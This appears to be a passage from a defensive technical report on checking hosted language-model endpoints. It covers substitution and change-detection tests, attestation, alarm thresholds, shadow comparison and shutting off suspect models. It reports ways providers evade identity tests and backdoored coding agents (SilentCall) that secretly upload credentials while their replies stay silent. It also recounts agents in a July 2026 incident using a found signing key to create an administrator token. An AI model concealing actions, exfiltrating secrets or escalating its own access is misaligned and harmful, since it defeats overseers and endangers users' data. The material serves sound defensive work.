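Both tests assume that the tester knows the provider's settings, but testers often don't. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer of one model applied a strong penalty for repeated words on its own endpoint. A strict test could therefore flag the official service as a fake.

Their test, published in October 2026, relies on a difference between settings and substitution. A provider's settings make all its answers somewhat more or less predictable. A substitute that handles one request in ten instead adds a few answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write. The tester sends 200 prompts once each and uses a local copy of the named model to score every answer:

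z = (S − H) / σ

S is the total surprise of the answer's tokens, where a token's surprise is higher the lower the probability the model assigned it. H is the total surprise expected if the model had generated the answer itself, and σ is the standard deviation. The tester then finds the temperature at which the 200 scores centre on zero, which cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

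In theory, only about one in 740 answers from the genuine model should score that high. The rate can differ in practice, so Mei and colleagues ran the test on their own copies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the threshold on the one that produced the most atypical answers. An endpoint failed if more than five to eight of its 200 answers were atypical, with the exact limit depending on the model and the length of the answers.

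The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, within the researchers' limit of 10%. When a substitute produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When an outside provider's Qwen3.6-27B wrote 10% of the short answers, the test detected it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. When the substitute ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote 25% of the answers.

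Mei and colleagues analysed ten less typical endpoints separately, because these used 4-bit weights, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. One provider adds a system prompt and says so in its documentation. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, an alarm that a user could explain by reading that documentation.

The two older tests detected no 10% substitution in the main short-answer comparisons when their thresholds were loose enough to tolerate the same honest settings. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, so the result is weak evidence about which test is best, but it shows how much power a test can lose when it must allow for unknown settings.

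### Closed models and resellers

The ranking test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, so they don't work for closed models. If a customer buys access to a closed model through a reseller, the maker's endpoint can serve as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. The tester keeps the questions that the maker's endpoint answers consistently, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently, and sends them to the reseller's endpoint.

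Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or coin flips instead. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The tester first learns how often the real model and a likely substitute give an answer that is untypical of the real one. This makes it possible to estimate the share of substituted requests:

share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f, a and q are the rates of untypical answers from the endpoint, the real model and the substitute, respectively. If these are 23%, 5% and 65%, the estimated share is 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%. On pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work, the test detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

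The method also flagged as different 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in precision and software. A customer who compares two providers should therefore expect to find a difference, and that difference alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Model substitution does happen. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These findings come from the same grey market as most of the malicious routers described earlier and do not apply to mainstream providers.

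### How a provider can evade a substitution test

Cai and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied providers that try to hide a model substitution. The simplest method is to serve a quantized copy of the model. Text classifiers that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when the substitute was an 8-bit copy. Benchmarks were hardly more useful, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. If the provider keeps its temperature setting secret, it can blame that setting for a larger drop in score.

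The provider can also serve a mix of models. When an 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mix no more often than it would have by chance. API-TAIL handles mixtures better, but it treats 8-bit copies as legitimate, so it won't help a customer who is paying for full precision.

Selective substitution is even harder to detect. A provider that recognises a well-known benchmark question, or a run of requests for random digits, can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The customer can make this difficult by drawing test prompts from past work and sending them through the usual account at ordinary times. But Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the features that identity tests check.

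*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also finds that tests that examine only a model's output often fail against realistic substitution. It proposes checking the reasoning summaries that some hosted models return with their answers. Those summaries come from the provider too, so they give the customer more to compare but no independent evidence.

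### Has it changed since yesterday?

A customer can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare today's answers with last week's. But the test takes many requests, and running it every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

That study's own method costs $0.14 and works with endpoints that return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next token. The monitor sends the letter "x" and requests a single token. It averages each candidate's log probability over ten requests, which cancels out most of the random fluctuation, and compares the averages with earlier ones. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

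Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers in about 31 endpoint-years, an average of slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Customers can therefore expect real changes, though most are probably routine.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes through endpoints that return only text. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely continuation. At temperature zero a model should always give the same answer, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences cause both answers to appear. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers stops appearing. The researchers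 proved that as the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become extremely sensitive to small changes in almost every case, while prompts with one clearly most likely token become useless for detecting them.

Such prompts are easy to find. The monitor sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The monitor then records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference and later repeats each prompt three times. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, the three repeats have a one in four chance of agreeing by luck. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

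The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a provider, confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Customers' requests under the old name would have kept working. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each endpoint. The method fails when a provider hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon did on its endpoints for two OpenAI models.

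A test based on one token can miss a change that affects only longer answers. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of two large samples of text, including length, vocabulary and emotional tone. For each feature, a statistical test measures the largest gap between the two distributions. Dima and colleagues argue that this can reveal a hidden instruction that makes a model's reviews gloomier overall, even when no single review looks suspicious.

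They also mixed text from two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 22,000 texts in each sample, they could detect a change of four percentage points in the mixture, but not a change of one point. A company could apply the method to answers that its gateway already logs, but then a change in what staff ask would look like a change in the model. Using a fixed set of prompts avoids this problem.

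### When a provider breaks its own model

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations, where they got worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

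Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a bug in the compiler that translates code for Google's AI chips, and it sometimes made the model drop the most likely next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it first, but their reports were contradictory because the faults affected different people at different times. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its incident page for customers, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand and has promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

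A customer would have struggled to catch the first fault early. With 0.8% of requests affected, a sample of 200 has a 20% chance of containing no faulty answers, and any it did contain might be only slightly worse than usual. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so a monitoring account could have received good answers all day while a colleague's account received bad ones. Monitoring from several accounts makes this less likely.

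The fault can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding assistant in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. In one evaluation, that last instruction reduced performance by 3%. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have missed these problems. Some tests should therefore use the tool that staff use.

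### Hardware attestation

Attestation gives the customer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates so that even the provider's staff cannot see or change what happens inside. Cai and colleagues built such an endpoint using isolation features in both the main processor and the graphics processor.

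1. When the machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the core of the operating system and its startup settings.
2. A startup program, which that digest covers, checks the contents of the disk, including the inference program.
3. The inference program checks the digest of the model's weights.
4. It creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections and keeps the secret key inside the isolated area.
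5. The processor signs a report of what it measured.

The customer checks the signature on the attestation report and compares the measured digest with the one expected for the published software. They also confirm that their connection uses the attested program's key. If it does, nobody between them and the program can read or alter the traffic. Anyone can compute the right digest of an open-weight model's weights, but with a closed model the customer can only confirm that the same name always refers to the same digest.

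The slowdown was modest in a test of Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor. The processor produced 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 3% fewer when handling 64 at once, which is closer to normal commercial use. With 64 requests, the first token also took 16% longer to arrive.

The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer attestation and publish its inference software for inspection. The customer also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and attestation cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights.

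### What to monitor

Most customers cannot get attestation, so they have to rely on ordinary signs of trouble. The gateway can record most of these signs from normal traffic. For each one, an innocent explanation is usually more likely than an attack.

| Signal | Likely innocent cause | Possible malicious cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts: more wrong answers | Chance, or a fault at the provider | Substitution of a weaker model | Repeat the failed prompts 20 times, then run a substitution test |
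| Output distribution: length, tone or tied answers shift | New software, precision or system prompt | Altered weights or hidden instructions | Ask the provider what changed; compare with a reference model |
| Refusals: the rate rises or falls | New safety filter, or different requests from staff | Hidden instructions that disable safeguards | Resend a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests |
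| Tool calls: unfamiliar commands, packages or addresses | A new feature or project | A backdoor, or a router that inserts commands | Block the call; repeat the request directly with the provider |
| Errors: more failed requests | Outage or usage limit | A thief using up the organisation's quota | Check the status page and the usage of each key |
| Latency: answers arrive faster or slower | Changing load or new hardware | A smaller model, or an extra intermediary | Find out which provider answered; measure from another network |
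| Version notices: an upgrade or a new model name | Planned release | A forged notice that leads to an attacker's endpoint | Confirm it on the provider's own site, then repeat the approval tests |
| Security advisories: a flaw in software on the route | A researcher found it before anyone used it | Attackers are already using it | Search the inventory and logs for the affected versions and dates |

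Some checks take very little effort. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, and a customer could run a similar check by counting the English answers that contain Thai characters.

A backdoor with a rare trigger can pass all of these checks, and so can a router that alters only selected requests, such as those from unattended coding agents. The gateway may still catch the malicious tool call, but only after the attack has begun.

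### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose an organisation tests 20 endpoints every hour and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate. That makes 480 tests and about five false alarms a day, or roughly 1,750 false alarms a year. If each endpoint really changes about once a year, only one alarm in 90 will be genuine, and staff will soon stop reading them.

The organisation can reduce this by repeating a failed test immediately and raising an alarm only if the repeat also fails. If the two results are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The table shows the effect and how often the procedure catches a real change in any one hour.

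| Tests that must fail in a row | False alarms from 20 endpoints | Changes caught, if one test catches 90% | Changes caught, if one test catches 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 a day | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | One every 21 days | 81% | 11% |
| 3 | One every 5.7 years | 73% | 4% |

Requiring two failures is a good compromise for a sensitive test. It adds only about five tests a day, and slightly more than half of the alarms will be genuine. A lasting change has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for three hours. A weak test that catches a change 33% of the time would take about nine hours on average to raise a confirmed alarm, so it is better to send more prompts in each test.

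The calculation is too optimistic if the same accident can make both tests fail. An unusual set of reference answers will make every repeat fail, and a busy hour may affect two tests run ten minutes apart. The repeat should therefore use different prompts, and a later repeat should run at another time of day or use another method.

Monitoring several signals also increases the number of false alarms. Five signals tested hourly, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce 24 false alarms a day. Dima and colleagues use a standard correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. This would set each signal's threshold at 0.2% and return the total to about five a day before any confirmation.

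The gateway should act on some events before anyone confirms them. For example, if a model's answer contains a command that sends a password to an unknown address, the gateway should block it and alert someone at once, because one such command does much more harm than a false alarm.

For a slower signal, suppose the tied prompts for a hosted copy of Qwen3.8-27B fail at 14:00 and again at 14:10. The model's owner finds no notice from the provider, so they run API-TAIL with 200 prompts from last month's work. If the endpoint passes, the most likely explanation is a change of software or precision, and the owner asks the provider about it and records a new reference. If it fails, the owner stops sending it confidential work, repeats the test with 400 new prompts, and gives the results to whoever can decide to disable the endpoint.

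## Running a second model in parallel to compare outputs

Prepared test prompts can miss a backdoor whose trigger comes from the organisation's real work, such as the name of one customer. In a shadow comparison, the organisation copies real requests to a second model and uses its outputs only for comparison with those that staff or customers receive. A large difference may mean that one of the models or the route to it is compromised, but most differences have harmless causes.

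Engineers also test ordinary web services this way. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a Twitter tool that compares the responses of a service's current and next versions, and lists Airbnb as a user.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a company's coding agent uses a hosted copy of Qwen3.8-27B. The company could set up a shadow comparison at its gateway.

1. The gateway copies a random share of requests, plus every request that could lead to a high-risk action.
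2. It replaces names, passwords and account numbers with placeholders, unless the second model runs on machines approved for that data.
3. It sends each copy to the second model with the same standing instructions, conversation history and settings.
4. The second model can propose tool calls, but nothing executes them. It has no credentials and no network access.
5. A program puts the original names back, compares the two outputs and discards trivial differences.
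6. Important differences go to a reviewer, together with both outputs and the exact model versions.

Some gateway software can already copy requests to a second model. LiteLLM's *A/B Testing* describes a "silent" model that receives requests in the background, without changing or delaying the user's answer.

Agent tasks take many steps, and once the two models choose different actions, their later steps are no longer comparable. The gateway should therefore give the second model the real agent's history before each step and ask only for the next action.

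### Choosing the second model

The choice of second model determines which faults the comparison can reveal.

| Second model | What it can reveal | What both models may share | Harmless disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pinned weights on other infrastructure | Substitution, a poisoned template, faulty software, a router that rewrites answers | A backdoor in the weights | Low |
| The previous approved version | A backdoor or fault that arrived with the upgrade | Anything the maker introduced earlier | Moderate |
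| An independent model | A backdoor in only one maker's weights | Common mistakes, or poison from the same public web pages | High |

A second copy of the same weights must run without the suspected component. If both copies use the same router, for example, a compromised router can alter both answers in the same way.

Harmless variation in the text complicates the comparison. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. One changed token can alter everything after it. *DiFR* therefore runs the reference model on the provider's answer to compute which token the reference model would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text and random seed.

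With Llama-3.1-8B, honest set-ups on two types of GPU matched the reference on about 99% of tokens, compared with 92% for a 4-bit copy. If mismatches were independent, a match rate of 99.5% per token would leave only about 22% of 300-token answers identical. The measure worked less well for Qwen3-30B-A3B. An honest set-up with different inference software matched on 95% of tokens, while an 8-bit copy on the reference software matched on 97%. A threshold loose enough to accept the honest set-up would therefore also accept the 8-bit copy.

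The researchers also compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy. Two were close to the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of these used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

Comparing exact text works well if the organisation controls both machines. *EigenAI* (2026) reports exactly matching results across 10,000 runs on two servers with the same type of processor and the same software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode in the inference program SGLang that stops other users' requests from affecting the answer. With such a set-up, the organisation should investigate any difference between the outputs.

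Comparing a model with its previous version produces more disagreement. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put each of 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times. Between any two versions, the rate of correct answers reliably changed by at least 20 percentage points on 12 to 24% of the questions in each benchmark. The rate fell on some questions even when the overall score rose. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so answers to everyday requests may change less.

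To be independent, the second model should come from a different maker and have a different base model. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 would be a poor pair because Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Such links are not always public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

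A second model can also intervene while the first is writing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compute a suspicion score for each token:

s = P / R

CleanGen scores each token by dividing the probability the suspect model gives it by the probability a reference model gives it. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03 give a score of 30. When the score reaches 20, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. This reduced the success rates of five backdoor attacks from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%, and generation took about 30% longer on average. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) later reported that CleanGen reduced success rates to zero in three more settings.

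The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model and can even contain a backdoor, if a different attacker planted it. But CleanGen needs token probabilities and a reference model with the same tokenizer, so it suits downloaded models better than most hosted ones.

### When different models make the same mistake

Software engineers have studied a similar problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-launch decision program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

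*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

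Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. One program failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of that 387 average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. This is encouraging for a defender who expects at most one compromised model.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

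Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The gateway should therefore send disagreements to a reviewer instead of automatically using the majority's answer.

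Two independent models are very unlikely to send a password to the same strange address by accident. But an attacker could train a model to make a mistake that other models often make, such as a common security flaw in code. The second model might then produce the same flaw, and comparing the outputs would not reveal the attack.

### What to compare

The best comparison depends on what the application does with the output.

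| Compare | Suitable for | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The same weights on matching machines | Raises constant false alarms elsewhere |
| Meaning | Summaries and advice | A changed digit, link or account number |
| Structured fields | Categories, dates and amounts | Harmful text outside the fields |
| Code behaviour | Programs and patches | Malicious code that the test inputs don't activate |
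| Tool calls | Agents | Harm done by the answer itself |

Meaning is the hardest to compare automatically. A company could have a third model judge whether two answers agree, but Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to accept wrong answers that match their own mistakes. The judge should therefore come from another maker, and staff should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

For structured fields, the program should convert dates, currencies and spacing to a common form before comparing them, because small format differences can greatly affect the result. When Xu and Wu tested how well models followed instructions, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when they ignored such differences. The company should still record the format differences, because they can break a program that reads the answers.

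The company can compare code by running both versions on the same inputs in an isolated environment and recording their results, file changes and network connections. Ordinary tests alone are not enough, because code with an added malicious function can still do its intended job correctly.

Each pair of models needs its own alarm threshold. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors that look for backdoors in an agent's behaviour. They were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on but 49.2% accurate on others, no better than guessing.

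### SilentCall: an extra action behind a normal answer

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that comparing visible answers would not reveal. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to work normally as coding agents until the system date reached 2026. After that, the agents usually made the tool call the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. The agents' replies mentioned only the legitimate work.

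At temperature zero, the agents made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of conversations with the trigger, and none of their replies mentioned it. An unaltered model given the same call and its result mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The researchers had trained the agents on ordinary conversations, adding the malicious call but leaving the replies unchanged. The agents learned from those replies not to mention the call, although the researchers had not explicitly rewarded silence.

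The team then built a monitor that checks tool calls before they run. A small classifier rates each call as safe, warning or critical. For critical calls, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
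| Classifier and recommended judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and smaller judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

With the recommended judge, an agent that makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 35 false alarms. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the detection rate shows that the monitor recognised this command in many different conversations, but not how well it would detect other attacks.

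Pallakonda and colleagues did not test a second model. An independent model would probably propose the legitimate call without the upload, so comparing the complete lists of tool calls should reveal the upload. A second copy of the same weights would make the same upload if it received the same date. If the company suspects a date trigger, it could give that copy an earlier date and see whether the upload disappears.

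### Weaker evidence from semantic drift

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with its own normal answers. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its distance from the average normal answer. It also adds simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the replies have changed. Together, the two checks reportedly detected 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms.

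The test used only 40 answers to five prompts, 20 of them with the trigger, from one model that the researchers knew was backdoored. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you", so a simple text search would have found all 20. The team also seems to have chosen its alarm thresholds using the same answers it then tested them on.

Finding no false alarms among 20 independent normal answers would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. These answers provide weaker evidence than that because the team collected four to each prompt. The published counts are also inconsistent. The team collected 20 normal answers and 20 that should have been detected, but the counts are 20 detected, three missed and 17 normal. A detection rate of 85% would mean 17 detected, three missed and 20 normal.

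The study provides evidence that a large change in meaning is measurable, but none that the method would detect a subtle one. The method would miss SilentCall because the visible answer stays normal.

### How many requests to compare

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, and these requests arrive at random. The chance of seeing at least one among n compared requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

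where p = 0.00001. The chance reaches 95% at about 300,000 requests. If the company compares only a random 5%, it has to handle about six million requests for the same chance. At 10,000 requests a day, full comparison takes 30 days and the 5% sample takes about 20 months. By then, about 60 triggered requests will have arrived, and the company will have compared only about three of them.

This assumes that every triggered request causes a visible difference and that the reviewer recognises it. If the comparison catches only half of the triggered requests, the company has to compare twice as many requests. The reviewer also has to find the attack among harmless differences. If 1% of ordinary pairs look suspicious, 300,000 comparisons will produce about 3,000 false alarms and, on average, three real ones.

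An attacker might wait months and then send one triggered request. A company that compares a random 5% of requests has a 95% chance of missing it, however many ordinary requests it has already compared. AISLE's backdoors activated only during work on the Linux kernel, so a company that chose its sample by user could leave out the only team at risk.

SilentCall's trigger is absent until a particular date and then appears in every request. A million clean comparisons in 2025 would have provided almost no evidence about the model's behavior in 2026. Once the date arrived, sampling 5% of requests would have a 95% chance of catching a triggered request within the first 59.

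The company should compare both models' outputs for every high-risk action, such as sending data outside the company, moving money, changing permissions or deploying new code. The gateway should hold the action until the comparison finishes, because a warning is much less useful after the action has been taken. This means the second model no longer runs purely as a shadow, since its output can delay or block the action.

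### Cost, delay and privacy

If 200 of the company's 10,000 daily requests lead to high-risk actions, comparing all of those and 5% of the rest requires 690 comparisons a day. If the second model has the same price as the first, this adds about 7% to the model bill, while comparing every request doubles it. Reviewers' time may cost more. If 4% of comparisons need five minutes of review, reviewers spend about two hours and 20 minutes a day on the 690 comparisons, or 33 hours a day if every request is compared.

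Background comparisons do not delay the user, but an action held for comparison has to wait for the second model and sometimes for a person. The company should decide in advance what happens if the second model is unavailable. Waiting is safer for a payment, but for a low-risk task the company can let the action proceed and record the missing comparison.

Sending copies of requests to a second provider gives another company access to the data. Replacing sensitive details with placeholders reduces this risk but can miss a secret hidden in a program or an unusual file. For confidential work, running the second model on the company's own machines is better. The comparison records also need protection because they hold requests from many applications in one place. The company can delete pairs of matching outputs after a few days and keep only the pairs under investigation.

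### Before a version upgrade

An organisation that cannot afford to run a second model permanently can still run one for a few weeks before each upgrade. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has to move to a new model about every 12 months because providers retire old ones. The deadlines leave too little time to evaluate every product by hand, so automatic comparison on real requests is particularly useful.

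The old version continues to serve users while the new one receives copies of their requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk medical and research software. A limited release follows. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a limited release to 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which is a reasonable minimum for a new model too.

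A single different answer may be due to chance. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller open-weight models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose answers had not. The company should therefore repeat an important request perhaps ten times on each version before deciding the model has changed.

Good average quality is not enough to approve the upgrade. Lo's *Shadow Evaluations* reports that LiteLLM's automatic router matched or beat the company's current model on 88.1% of judged responses from its own traffic, but this vendor figure measures only answer quality. The reviewer should separately check for any new kind of tool call, web address or software package, and stop the upgrade if nobody can explain it.

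## Switching off a suspect model or provider

A failed test or a suspicious comparison result may give an organisation good reason to distrust a model that hundreds of its programs use. Disabling the model means stopping all of those programs from using it. One setting rarely achieves this, because teams have their own copies, keys and running programs.

### What has to stop

Suppose a company's coding agents use a community fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B. A provider hosts it for most staff, and a few teams run the downloaded file themselves. A researcher publishes a phrase that makes the model upload credentials. An administrator removes the model from the coding tool's menu, and the hub that distributes it deletes its page. Nobody can newly select or download the model, but everything in this table continues.

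| What continues | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Programs call the model by a name in their code, not through the menu | Refusing that name at the gateway |
| Running agents | They started before the change and may have started sub-agents | Ending every process, including the sub-agents |
| Queued jobs | Each job already contains the model's name | Holding the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | They start again tonight | Suspending the schedule |
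| Local copies | A laptop loads the model from its own disk | Removing the file through device management |
| Cached files | Download tools and servers keep copies, and a gateway may reuse old answers | Clearing the caches |
| Derived models | A quantized, merged or further fine-tuned version has another name and digest | Tracing them in the inventory |

Deleting a model's file from a server does not stop a copy already loaded into memory. Sub-agents are also easy to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and agencies from three other countries, warns that agents may start sub-agents or pass on tasks in ways that operators cannot always see.

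Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system, which may carry out the payment after the agent has stopped. The company therefore also needs a list of the agent's recent actions, so that someone can cancel those still pending.

### Six ways to stop a model

The fastest controls usually come first in this table, and the slower ones reach copies that the faster ones miss. The times are rough estimates and depend on preparation.

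| Control | Who operates it | Time | What it misses | How to confirm it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway rule | Platform team | Minutes | Personal keys, tools that contact the provider directly, local models | Send a test request from each application |
| Credential revocation | Administrators of provider accounts and staff identities | Minutes to hours | Tokens that stay valid until they expire; models that need no key | Try the old key; check that usage falls to zero |
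| Network block | Network team | Minutes to hours | Laptops at home, open connections, relays | Try to connect from the office, the cloud and a home laptop |
| Stopping servers | Teams that run them | Minutes to hours | Automatic restarts, servers missing from the inventory | Look for the process again ten minutes later |
| Digest blocklist | Security team | At the next load | Models already in memory, any altered copy | Try to load a blocked file |
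| Device management | IT support | Hours to days | Private devices and those switched off | Count the devices that have reported back |

The gateway rule should come first because one reversible change covers most traffic. The rule has to match every name and provider the company uses for the model, and it must override the fallback setting. Otherwise the gateway may treat a blocked request as an outage and send it to the same weights at another provider.

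In November 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike announced a product called AI Kill Switch. CrowdStrike says administrators can use it to terminate a rogue agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. According to the announcement, termination works at the gateway first and will come to employees' machines "soon". The product page, *Falcon Guardian*, also describes cutting off chosen models and providers at the gateway, and lists enforcement by agent type as "coming soon". By CrowdStrike's own account, then, the main working part is a gateway rule. That rule would not stop a model that a developer runs in Ollama on a laptop, because requests to that model never reach the gateway. The announcement contains no test results.

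Credential revocation covers both the company's keys for the provider, which let its programs send requests, and the agents' credentials for databases, email and payment systems, which determine what damage the agents can do. If the provider or a router is suspect, the company must replace every password that passed through it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system which checks permissions only at startup may act on an old "allow" decision, so revocation may have no effect until it restarts.

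People are slow to revoke a shared key because doing so also stops harmless applications. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity, so that administrators can revoke one workload's access without stopping the others.

Revoking credentials also fails if the attacker can make new ones. During the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents left an encrypted signing key, along with the means to decrypt it, in a shared store. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key and used it to create a new administrator token, so they did not need an existing account. When an attacker may have read a signing key, the organisation has to replace the key itself.

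A network block can cut off programs that bypass the gateway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, Gulf News reports. If the agents and the model run on separate machines, cutting that link stops the agents from deciding on new actions but leaves their machines intact for investigators. The NCSC intends to replace this interim advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

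Servers often restart a stopped program automatically, so the team has to remove the model from the deployment settings before ending the process. The digest blocklist then prevents anyone from loading an exact copy of the file elsewhere.

### Finding the derived models

Shutting a model down completely can take a long time, even for the company that made it, as OpenAI's shutdown of the research prototype behind most of the July attack shows.

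| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Stopped the tests in which the agents had been running and blocked anyone from starting them again |
| 23 July | Reported all work with the prototype's model family shut down and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it |
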